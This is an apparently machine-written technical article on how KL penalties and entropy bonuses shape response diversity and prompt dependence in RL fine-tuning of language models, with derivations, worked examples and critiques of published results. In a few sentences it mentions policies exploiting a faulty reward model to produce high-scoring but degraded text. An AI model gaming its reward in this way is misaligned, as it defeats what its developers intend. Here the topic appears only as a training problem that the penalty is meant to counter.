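# KL penalties and entropy bonuses in the reinforcement learning of language models: their effects on the diversity of responses and on dependence on the prompt

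## What are these regularisers, and what do diversity and dependence on the prompt mean?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own output. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring rule rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use RL late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and usually after it has imitated example conversations. Many add two more terms to the score. One is a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, with drift measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The other is a bonus for randomness, measured by entropy. Such terms are called regularisers, and neither of these two depends on whether a response was right.

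RL tends to narrow what a model writes, and this can happen in two ways. Repeated samples from one prompt can become alike, or the reasoning can stop differing from one prompt to the next, and either can happen without the other.

### One update

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one according to these probabilities. The product of the sampled tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole response y given the prompt x, written π(y|x). In RL this distribution is called the policy, and training changes it.

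Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?". To begin the update, the model samples, say, four responses, each with some reasoning and a final answer. Each response then gets a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that network with a program. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical program as a verifier that checks the answer or executes tests. For this prompt, the program returns 1 if the final answer is 408 and 0 otherwise.

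A raw reward doesn't show how a response compares with what the model usually achieves on that prompt, so the procedure converts rewards into advantages. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR, does this by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If two of the four responses are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right responses receive an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one is right, it receives +1.73 and the three wrong ones receive −0.58 each. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

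GRPO is based on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an extra network to predict the expected reward for use as the baseline. GRPO drops this network to save memory. Its division by the standard deviation is disputed because it inflates the advantages on prompts where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves it out.

The last step changes the weights. For each response, the procedure computes the direction in weight space that would make the response more probable (the gradient of log π(y|x)), multiplies it by the advantage, and averages over the samples. A small step along that average raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones. PPO and GRPO also stop adjusting a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the intended direction. The updated model then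 samples new responses, and the cycle repeats. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents that act over several turns, ran up to 400 such cycles, each with 16 attempts at each of 8 prompts.

The loop can reinforce only what the model samples, so a correct method that it has stopped producing receives no reward.

### The objective with both terms

With both regularisers in place, training seeks the policy that maximises

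J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)) + α · H(π(·|x)) ]

E is the average over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the policy samples. The reference model π₀ is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before RL began. The coefficients β and α set the strength of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Wang and colleagues write the standard objective for training agents in this form. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train two 8-billion-parameter models against each other and use both terms for each. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) lists both terms among the settings of its PPO and GRPO baselines. Other recipes use only one of the terms, or neither.

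Entropy measures how unpredictable the response is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A policy that always gives the same response has zero entropy, an even split between two responses has 1 bit, and an even split between four has 2 bits. (Training code uses natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.)

The KL divergence compares two distributions over the same responses:

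KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the trained policy and the reference model are identical and positive otherwise. The sum weights each response by its probability under the trained policy, so the large contributions come from responses that the policy now gives often and the reference model would rarely give. Lambert calls this direction the reverse KL, but papers use "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently, so the order of the two arguments is the safer guide.

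For a small case, take the prompt "Name a fruit" and allow only four responses. The reference model answers apple half the time, pear a quarter of the time, and plum and quince an eighth of the time each. Here are four policies that training might produce, with all values in bits:

| Policy | Entropy H(π) | Average of log π₀ | KL(π ‖ π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference model | 1.75 | −1.75 | 0 |
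| Each fruit a quarter of the time | 2 | −2.25 | 0.25 |
| Always apple | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Always quince | 0 | −3 | 3 |

An entropy bonus is the same for a model that always answers "apple" as for one that always answers "quince", since both have zero entropy. A KL penalty is three times as large for the model that always answers "quince", because the reference model rarely gives that answer.

The columns obey an identity, which follows from splitting the logarithm of the ratio in the definition of KL:

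−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + E[ log π₀(y|x) ]

For the even split, 2 − 2.25 = −0.25. Substituting the identity into the objective turns it into

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) + β log π₀(y|x) ] + (α + β) · E[ H(π(·|x)) ]

So a KL penalty of strength β already contains an entropy bonus of strength β, plus a reward for text that is likely under the reference model. A recipe that keeps its KL penalty still has an entropy bonus even when α is zero.

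A KL penalty on its own pulls the policy towards the reference model's amount of randomness, whatever that is, so the identity does not guarantee variety. For example, the even split over fruits has more entropy than the reference model, and the penalty would pull it back from 2 bits towards 1.75. The policy that maximises the whole objective is the reference distribution reweighted by reward and, if α is above zero, somewhat flattened.

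A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. For each sampled token, it subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, as in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A single estimate can be negative even though the divergence never is. Under the even split, a draw of apple contributes −1 bit, pear contributes 0, and plum or quince contributes +1, so the average is 0.25 bits.

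Implementations differ in where they put this quantity. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) subtracted it from the reward, and PPO for language models has generally done the same, token by token. GRPO in its standard form adds the KL penalty to the loss instead, so the penalty is not included in the normalisation that produces the advantages.

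Researchers choose β by tuning. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments they therefore set a target distance and adjusted β to reach it, by at most 2 per cent per update. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, reports a schedule in which β starts at 0.005, falls to 0.001 at step 40 and reaches zero at step 80.

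### Why developers added them

Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on human judgments and gave several reasons for the KL penalty, one of which was to keep the text fluent. In their style tasks, people judged whether a continuation was positive in sentiment or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the continuation coherent and on topic. They also ran a test that used a sentiment classifier's output as a known reward, and a policy allowed to move further from the original model earned a higher reward but wrote less natural text.

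Another reason for the penalty was that the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. A policy that moves away from such text can find responses that score well but read badly. Lambert's examples of optimisation going wrong include repeated text, switches between languages and strings of special characters. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives similar reasons for the penalty: stable results, fluency and less gaming of the reward. A faulty reward model is less of a concern in RLVR, where a program checks the answer. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common with the move to reasoning models, and that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning turn them off entirely.

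From the start, the KL penalty was also meant to keep responses varied. Ziegler and colleagues noted that it acts as an entropy bonus, and the identity above makes this exact. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) stated that the first purpose of its KL term was to encourage exploration and deter the policy from collapsing to a single mode.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the loss of diversity comes from the reward objective itself. If one response has the highest reward, the policy that maximises expected reward gives that response every time. If several tie, it gives only those. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function prevents this, because the objective gives no reward for keeping a distribution. The paper's remedy is the KL penalty, which makes closeness to the original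 distribution part of the objective.

Korbak and colleagues consider the objection that someone who asks for a translation or a summary may only want the best one, and so has no reason to care about the rest of the distribution. They answer that a full distribution lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often worse than what one can get from many samples, for instance by taking the answer on which several lines of reasoning agree. Both points seem right to me, but they support variety as a means to those ends. They give no reason to want random differences that carry no information about the answer.

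*Magistral* (2025) describes the entropy bonus as a common strategy to encourage exploration and prevent entropy collapse, a rapid fall in the policy's entropy during training. Collapse is a problem because the update learns only from sampled responses, and a nearly certain policy gives it little to compare. In a *ReToolSQL* run without a KL penalty, the entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within the first 40 steps. Juneja and colleagues also had a mathematical motive. Either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus makes the objective strongly concave in the policy, which yields convergence guarantees for their two-player game, though they note that the same does not hold for the weights of a neural network.

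### Variety within a prompt and dependence on the prompt

Let X be a prompt drawn at random from the training set and Z the reasoning that the policy writes for it. In the multi-turn setting of Wang and colleagues, X is everything in the model's context before it starts to reason at a given turn, and Z is the reasoning at that turn, excluding the action that follows.

Within-prompt diversity, H(Z|X), is the entropy of the reasoning for one prompt, averaged over prompts. Total diversity, H(Z), is the entropy of the reasoning after someone has pooled the samples from all prompts and thrown away the labels. The gap between them is the mutual information I(X;Z), or input dependence:

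H(Z) = H(Z|X) + I(X;Z)

Mutual information, I(X;Z), can also be understood as how much seeing a piece of reasoning helps an observer guess the prompt behind it. It is the average number of bits by which the reasoning reduces the observer's uncertainty about the prompt. It cannot be negative or exceed the entropy of the prompts, which is 1 bit for two equally likely prompts and 6 bits for 64.

This example has two equally likely prompts and four possible texts, a, b, c and d. If a policy can produce two texts for a prompt, each is equally likely. The names in the last column come from Wang and colleagues, and the values are in bits.

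| Policy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Within-prompt diversity | Input dependence | Total diversity | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or b | c or d | 1 | 1 | 2 | Diverse reasoning |
| 2 | a or b | a or b | 1 | 0 | 1 | Template collapse |
| 3 | a | c | 0 | 1 | 1 | Compressed reasoning |
| 4 | a | a | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low-entropy collapse |

Under Policy 1, a reader who sees b can tell that the prompt was prompt 1, but could not have predicted from the prompt whether the response would be a or b. Policy 2 is just as varied on each prompt, but a reader can't tell from the response which prompt was given. Policy 3 is fully predictable given the prompt and fully dependent on it. Policy 4 has neither diversity nor dependence on the prompt. Policies 2 and 3 have the same total diversity, so a researcher who measures the variety of samples pooled across prompts would find no difference between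 them.

Real policies fall between these extremes. Suppose a policy gives answer a to prompt 1 three times out of four and answer b otherwise, with the proportions reversed for prompt 2. Its total diversity is still 1 bit, of which about 0.81 bits is within-prompt diversity and 0.19 bits is input dependence.

The mutual information between prompts and responses is the average, over prompts, of the KL divergence from the policy's distribution for each prompt to its pooled distribution over all prompts. The KL penalty in the training objective instead compares the policy's distribution with the reference model's distribution for the same prompt, and the entropy bonus depends only on the policy's own distribution for that prompt. Neither formula contains the pooled distribution, so neither directly rewards or penalises a difference between the responses to two prompts.

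High values do not guarantee good responses. Policy 3 might be wrong on both prompts, and reasoning that only copies out the question would reveal the prompt perfectly. Low values can also be harmless. Mao and colleagues point out that when a mathematical problem has a unique answer Y, the conditional entropy H(Y|X) is zero, so a model that always answers correctly has no within-prompt diversity in its final answers. Its responses can differ only in how they reach the answer.

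### What the usual measures capture

The most common measure during training is token entropy, which is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in the sampled responses. The entropy of a whole response equals the sum of its token entropies, averaged over samples, so token entropy is a per-token version of H(Z|X). Even a small token entropy can allow a large number of different responses. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token response has 50 nats of entropy, the same as a uniform choice among about 5 × 10²¹ texts. Token entropy does not measure whether those texts use several methods of solution or one method in slightly different words.

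Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response to a prompt is independently correct with probability p, pass@k for that prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Variety raises pass@k only when it leads to correct answers. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves one problem and never the other. Both have an average pass@1 of 50 per cent. At k = 4, the first model's average rises to about 94 per cent, while the second's stays at 50.

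A policy can nonetheless have a high pass@k even if its responses do not depend on the prompt at all. Let a be the correct response to prompt 1 and b the correct response to prompt 2. Policy 2 draws a or b with equal probability for both prompts, so its pass@8 is 99.6 per cent on each. A policy that always gives a to prompt 1 and b to prompt 2 scores 100 per cent. The two policies differ by less than half a percentage point in pass@8, but by the full 1 bit in input dependence. Lucky guesses are less likely on real tasks with long answers, but tasks with few possible answers come close to this case.

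Counts of distinct solutions come closer to what people usually mean by diversity. A researcher samples many responses to one prompt, groups those that use the same method or reach the same answer, and counts the groups. The result depends on the grouping rule and ignores how often each group occurs. In the table, the count per prompt is two for Policies 1 and 2 and one for Policies 3 and 4, so it does not distinguish diverse reasoning from template collapse. Counting over the pooled samples gives four for Policy 1, two for Policies 2 and 3, and one for Policy 4, so it does not distinguish Policy 2 from Policy 3.

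None of these measures estimates I(X;Z). Estimating it requires comparing across prompts, for example by computing how probable each piece of reasoning would have been under other prompts.

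## Which distribution does a regularised objective aim at?

With a KL penalty, the training objective has a single best policy, given by a short formula. The formula shows how much variety the penalty keeps when several answers are right, and what an entropy bonus changes.

### The optimum for one prompt

Each prompt's term in the objective depends only on the policy's distribution for that prompt, so if these distributions could vary freely, training could maximise each term separately. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) start from this observation in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*. They adapt a frozen model by adding one fixed vector to its token scores, and they use the optimum for freely varying distributions as the target.

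Leave out the entropy bonus for now. For one prompt x, the objective is

Σ π(y|x) [ r(x, y) + β log π₀(y|x) − β log π(y|x) ]

The first two terms in the brackets equal β log w(y), where w(y) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Let Z(x) be the sum of w(y) over all responses, and let π*(y|x) = w(y)/Z(x). The values of π* add up to 1, so it is a distribution, and the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))

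Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The unique maximiser is therefore

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum, because dividing by Z(x) cancels the constant. If all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the optimum for that prompt is the reference model. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward.

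Juneja and colleagues derive the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. They note that the optimum approaches the reference model as β grows, and concentrates on the responses with the highest reward as β shrinks towards zero.

### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. They assume that rewards are at most zero, so that exp(r/β) is at most 1 and can be treated as a probability. Subtracting 1 from a verifier's rewards of 1 and 0 meets this condition and leaves the optimum unchanged.

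On this reading, a right answer counts as acceptable with probability 1, and a wrong one with probability exp(−1/β). The latter is about 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.000045 at β = 0.1, so a smaller β makes the evidence stricter. The posterior is the reference model's distribution given that the response counts as acceptable.

As β approaches zero, the posterior approaches the reference model's distribution restricted to right answers. One could sample from this restricted distribution without training, by drawing responses from the reference model and discarding the wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues get exactly this target at every β by scoring right answers 0 and wrong ones minus infinity. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. Its target gives zero probability to any text containing a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

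Dividing the rewritten objective by β gives log Z(x) minus the divergence from the policy to the posterior. With the shifted rewards, Z(x) is the probability that a response from the reference model counts as acceptable. The result is therefore a lower bound on the log of that probability, and raising the bound moves the policy towards the posterior. On this reading, training is what statisticians call variational inference. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), places RLHF within a wider family of methods that fix a target distribution and then train a model to match it, some of them with a different divergence.

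The Bayesian reading explains why the optimum is a distribution rather than a single best response, but it leaves the choice of β open. By choosing β, a developer sets the strength of the evidence, which the data would determine in an ordinary Bayesian problem. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers limited guidance on such settings and does not yet explain why expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in earlier RLHF experiments.

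### Two correct solutions

Suppose the reference model gives correct solution A with probability 0.08, correct solution B with probability 0.02, and wrong answers the rest of the time. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, except where the table below lists different rewards.

| Policy | A | B | Wrong | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 4 |
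| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.186 | 0.046 | 0.768 | 4 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.0004 | 4 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1, B earns 0.9 | 0.915 | 0.084 | 0.0005 | 10.9 |

At β = 1 the penalty is so strong that the optimal policy still answers wrongly three times out of four, while at β = 0.1 it is almost always right. In both cases A stays four times as likely as B, because the two solutions earn the same reward and so have the same multiplier. A KL penalty preserves the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded answers, so a method that the reference model rarely uses stays rare relative to the others.

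Unequal rewards multiply the ratio by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). If A earns 1 and B earns 0.9, that factor is e at β = 0.1, which raises the ratio from 4 to about 10.9. The same difference in reward would raise it to only 4.4 at β = 1, but to about 88,000 at β = 0.01, the value Juneja and colleagues used. A higher reward for B would lower the ratio, and at β = 0.1 B would become as likely as A if it earned 0.14 more than A.

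Differences of this size arise easily. One reward that Cohen and colleagues use subtracts the response's length, as a fraction of the 2,048-token limit, from its correctness score. Two correct solutions that differ in length by 205 tokens therefore differ in reward by 0.1. A reward model that gives each text its own score almost always creates such gaps between correct solutions, whereas a purely binary verifier creates none.

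Juneja and colleagues prove that the optimum gives every response a positive probability if the reference model does, and they conclude that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but positive probability is a weak guarantee. With a probability ratio of 88,000 to 1 and 16 samples per group, B would appear in only about one group in 5,500, so for most purposes the policy has only one solution.

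Cohen and colleagues derive a token-by-token form of the optimum. At each position, it multiplies the reference model's probability for a token by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions after that token. Suppose that half of the reference model's responses open with "Let", including every A, and half open with "Note", including every B. Then 16 per cent of the responses that open with "Let" are right, and 4 per cent of those that open with "Note". At β = 0.1 the optimum opens with "Let" 80 per cent of the time, which means that much of the choice between the solutions is made at the first word.

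### What an entropy bonus changes

With the bonus included, the coefficient on −log π(y|x) becomes α + β, and the same steps lead to

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(x, y)/(α+β))

The exponent on the reference probability is now below 1, which flattens the reference distribution. When α = β the exponent is one half, so each reference probability enters as its square root, and the ratio of A to B falls from 4 to 2. As α grows relative to β, the ratio approaches 1. The reward term also weakens, because α + β replaces β in its denominator. Juneja and colleagues set both coefficients to 0.01. At those values a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 148, compared with about 22,000 with the KL penalty alone.

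The flattening applies to individual texts, so the result depends on how many texts each kind of answer covers. Under the square root, a fixed amount of probability gets more weight when it is spread over more texts. A KL penalty alone has no such dependence. If a solution has a thousand wordings with the same reward, the probability of each is multiplied by the same factor, and so is their total.

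For example, suppose α = β = 0.1 and A, B and the wrong answers are each a single text. The optimum gives probability 0.657 to A, 0.328 to B and 0.015 to the wrong answer. If the wrong answers instead cover a thousand equally likely texts, their total probability rises to 0.32. With a million such texts it is 0.94, and the optimum is wrong more often than the reference model was. The ratio of A to B is 2 in all three cases, so the bonus makes the split between correct solutions more even but makes both of them rarer. A language model has far more ways to be wrong than this example includes, but correct solutions also have many wordings, and the outcome depends on how many texts there are of each kind.

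### Without either term

When both coefficients are zero, the formula no longer applies, and every mixture of A and B earns the same expected reward. A penalty that shrinks towards zero still selects the 80–20 split, but with no penalty, the split depends on the training procedure.

The procedure favours whichever answer is already ahead. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show this in a model with no sampling noise. They replace the language model with a table that holds one adjustable score, or logit, per answer. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum. Under exact gradient steps of vanishing size, the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

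d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = p_A · a_A − p_B · a_B

Here a is an answer's advantage, its reward minus the policy's average reward. The average reward in the example starts at 0.1, so both correct solutions have an advantage of 0.9. A's term is 0.072 and B's is 0.018, so the ratio of A's probability to B's grows even though their rewards are equal. Solving the equations for these starting values, with the wrong answers treated as one entry in the table, gives a ratio of about 27 when the policy is right 90 per cent of the time, about 88 at 99 per cent and about 276 at 99.9 per cent.

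Sinha and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but it is slower than that when rewards tie. The advantage of a correct solution equals the probability of a wrong answer, so it shrinks as the policy improves. The ratio still grows without limit, but only about threefold each time the error rate falls tenfold.

Sinha and colleagues also claim that the equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties, as long as the objective remains expected return. But an objective with either term added is no longer expected return, and its optimum is the one derived above. Their theorem therefore does not show that regularisation only delays collapse.

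Real training estimates the gradient from samples. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar table with K equally good answers, which earn 1, and one bad answer, which earns 0. It considers a simplified GRPO and REINFORCE, an older algorithm that multiplies each sample's gradient by its raw reward. Its theorem states that without a KL penalty, and with a small enough step size, it is certain (with probability 1) that the probability of a single good answer tends to 1 as the number of updates goes to infinity. Which good answer this is depends on chance.

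GRPO gives every right response in a group the same positive advantage if the group also contains a wrong response, and makes no update if it contains none. If the policy samples one right response, A, four times as often as another, B, then A's logit rises four times as much on average. This increases A's lead, so the next group contains even more copies of A, and the cycle repeats.

REINFORCE behaves in the same way while wrong answers remain, but the policy keeps changing after they are gone. Suppose only A and B are left, with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and the step size is 0.1. Sampling A adds 0.04 to the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's, and sampling B subtracts 0.16. A is sampled four times as often, so the average change is zero and the log ratio follows a random walk. The walk slows as the policy nears certainty, so the policy spends long periods giving almost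 only A or almost only B.

This case exposes a gap in the published proof. One of its lemmas requires the odds of the other answers against the leading one to fall on average at every update, once the bad answer's probability is below one half. Here the average odds of B against A rise from 0.25 to about 0.2508. The lemma fails for REINFORCE when wrong answers have a probability near zero, so the proof does not establish that the policy settles permanently on one answer. A policy that stays near one answer and occasionally switches to another would still give nearly identical responses at most points in training.

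The theorem also assumes an idealised learner with a separate parameter for each answer and unlimited training. In a language model, all responses share the same weights, so an update that favours one solution can also raise the probability of similar ones. The analysis identifies a pressure towards one answer, but it cannot predict how far a few hundred updates will move a model in that direction.

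For REINFORCE with a KL penalty, Dang and colleagues prove that if training converges, the good answers keep their initial proportions relative to one another. This agrees with the closed-form optimum, so the good answers cannot become more varied than they were under the starting policy. The starting policy may already have lost much of that variety. Dang and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems and found that longer supervised fine-tuning of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reduced the variety of its answers, its sequences of arithmetic operations and its wording.

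Their remedy was to average the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning. GRPO from the averaged model reached a higher pass@1 with less data than GRPO from either an early or a late checkpoint. The experiment compared starting points and did not vary β, so it is evidence that the starting policy matters but does not test the theorem about the penalty.

### How close training comes to the optimum

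Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from approximating the right one badly. The closed form describes only the target, which a network with a limited number of weights may be unable to represent for every prompt at once. Cohen and colleagues study an extreme case where one fixed vector of token adjustments has to serve every prompt and position. This vector reproduces the optimum only if the ideal adjustment has the same pattern everywhere, and their bound's allowance for the mismatch, measured in reward, grows with the square root of the response length. Even if the weights can represent the optimum, gradient training may not find it. Juneja and colleagues give the same caution about the equilibrium of their game.

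Stopping early also affects the resulting distribution, because a policy may not approach the optimum directly. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the gradient of the KL penalty is zero and only the reward drives the updates. These updates favour the more common solution, and the penalty influences them only once the policy has moved away from the reference model.

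With a penalty of β = 0.1 added to the exact-gradient equations, the ratio in the A and B example starts at 4 and reaches about 24 when accuracy is 90 per cent. It peaks at around 32, with accuracy near 97 per cent, then falls slowly back towards 4. A developer who stopped the run when accuracy levelled off would get a policy far more lopsided than either the reference model or the optimum, even though the penalty applied throughout. Sampling noise, clipped updates and shared weights would change these figures in a real run.

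## Does a KL penalty keep responses diverse in practice?

At the optimum of the penalised objective, answers with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. Training may not reach this optimum, sometimes because the penalty is implemented incorrectly. One way of computing the penalty has no effect on average, and another can push the policy away from the reference model. It is therefore hard to compare experiments on diversity without knowing how each one computed the penalty.

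### Three estimates of one divergence

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas for estimating the KL divergence from sampled responses. Each uses the ratio ρ = π₀(y|x)/π(y|x), which is the reference model's probability for the sampled response (or token) divided by the policy's:

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The first formula, k1, is the difference of log-probabilities, which is correct on average but often negative. The second, k2, is never negative, but its average differs somewhat from the divergence. The third, k3, adds ρ − 1 to k1. This does not change the average, because ρ averages 1 when sampling from the policy. It also ensures that k3 is never negative, because log ρ is never larger than ρ − 1.

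In the "Name a fruit" example, where the reference model favours apple and the policy gives all four fruits equal probability, k3 is 0.31 nats for apple, 0 for pear and 0.19 each for plum and quince. Both k1 and k3 average 0.173 nats, the true divergence, but the standard deviation is 0.11 for k3 and 0.57 for k1. k2 averages 0.180 nats, which is slightly too high.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the means were a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true divergence, while those of k2 and k3 were 1.42 times. When the means were a full standard deviation apart, the ratios were 2 for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3, and k2 overestimated the divergence by 25 per cent on average. He concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

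k3 loses its advantage over k1 as the distributions move further apart. For means two standard deviations apart, the same formulas give k3 a standard deviation of 3.5 times the true divergence, while k1's standard deviation equals the true divergence. k3 is noisier here because the ratio ρ becomes very large whenever the policy samples something to which it now assigns a low probability and the reference model assigns a high one. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes another way to reduce the noise, Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average.

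### Why an accurate estimate can give a wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and here an accurate estimator can fail. A change in the weights affects the average of an estimate k in two ways. It changes the value of k for each response, and it changes how often the policy samples each response:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π(y|x)]

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that each of the two usual implementations keeps only one of these terms. Adding the estimate to the loss and differentiating it gives E[∇k], because automatic differentiation does not pass through the sampling step. Subtracting the estimate from the reward gives the other term, because the estimate is then held fixed during differentiation.

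For k1, the term that the loss version keeps is zero. It is the average of ∇log π under the policy, which equals the gradient of the total probability, and the total is always 1. The reward version therefore gives k1's full gradient, while the loss version only adds noise that averages to zero. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows this in small tabular problems by training a policy that starts out different from the reference model on the penalty alone. Other versions generally reduce the divergence, but k1 in the loss does not.

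The fruit example shows what all four combinations do. Suppose the policy is a softmax over one logit per fruit, all fruits are currently equally likely, and β = 1. A correct penalty should raise apple and lower plum and quince. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results from training language models with each combination.

| Version | Average push on apple | On pear | On plum and on quince | Training of language models |
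|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | +0.217 | +0.043 | −0.130 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.033 | +0.043 | −0.005 | Collapse |
| k3 in the loss | +0.250 | 0 | −0.125 | Stable |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty lowers the probability of apple, the fruit that the policy already gives too rarely. Because k3 is never negative, it penalizes an answer whether the policy uses it too much or too little, and apple gets the largest penalty of the four. The combined update increases the divergence. In general, putting k3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence with its arguments swapped. Close to the reference model, the two divergences are almost equal, so their gradients nearly cancel.

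When k3 is in the loss, as GRPO made popular, the gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, and nothing else. This also pulls the policy towards the reference model, though with different strengths for different answers. In a long response, it works one token at a time. The penalty on a first word that leads to a very unusual solution depends only on how unlikely that word is, whereas the divergence of whole responses would also count the unusual tokens that follow.

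*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds k2 to the comparison. The value of k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but its gradient in the loss is k1 · ∇log π, which for a single choice equals the true KL gradient on average. An estimator's accuracy in measuring the KL is therefore a poor guide to its use in training. These results all assume that the samples come from the current policy. If they come from an older copy, every sample-based version of the penalty is biased unless the code corrects for the difference.

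### Training runs with each version

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems. They sampled five responses per prompt and compared each response's reward with the mean reward of the other four. They tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, Qwen trained normally at 0.05 and became unstable at 1, while Llama was unstable at every value except 0.1.

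The researchers suggest that k1 in the loss makes training unstable because it adds noise. Chance probably also affected which runs failed, since the noise is proportional to β but Llama failed at β = 0.05 and not at 0.1. The researchers also conclude that biased gradients make training unpredictable, but k3 in the loss is biased too and all its runs were stable. The direction of the bias explains the outcomes better, because k3 in the loss still pulls the policy back, while k3 in the reward may not.

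Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6.2 per cent higher, in relative terms, on two mathematics tests and 19.1 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.9 per cent) than in the sciences (3.7 per cent). Because the larger gain was in a different domain for each model, the experiment supports the overall ranking of the two versions more than any claim about generalisation.

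None of these scores measures variety. Shah and colleagues tracked the policy's entropy for Qwen, and it was lower with k1 in the reward, the more accurate version, than with k3 in the loss. They did not count distinct solutions, so the lower entropy might mean that the model used fewer methods, or only that its wording was more uniform.

In both stable versions, a smaller β gave higher accuracy. When the team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run with no penalty did best. But the penalty helped in asynchronous training, where older copies of the policy generate the responses while newer ones are being updated. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, asynchronous training was unstable without a penalty, and a β of only 0.005 stabilised it with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. A developer may therefore have a good reason to keep the penalty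 for stability, regardless of its effect on diversity.

### A summarisation test in which more penalty meant less variety

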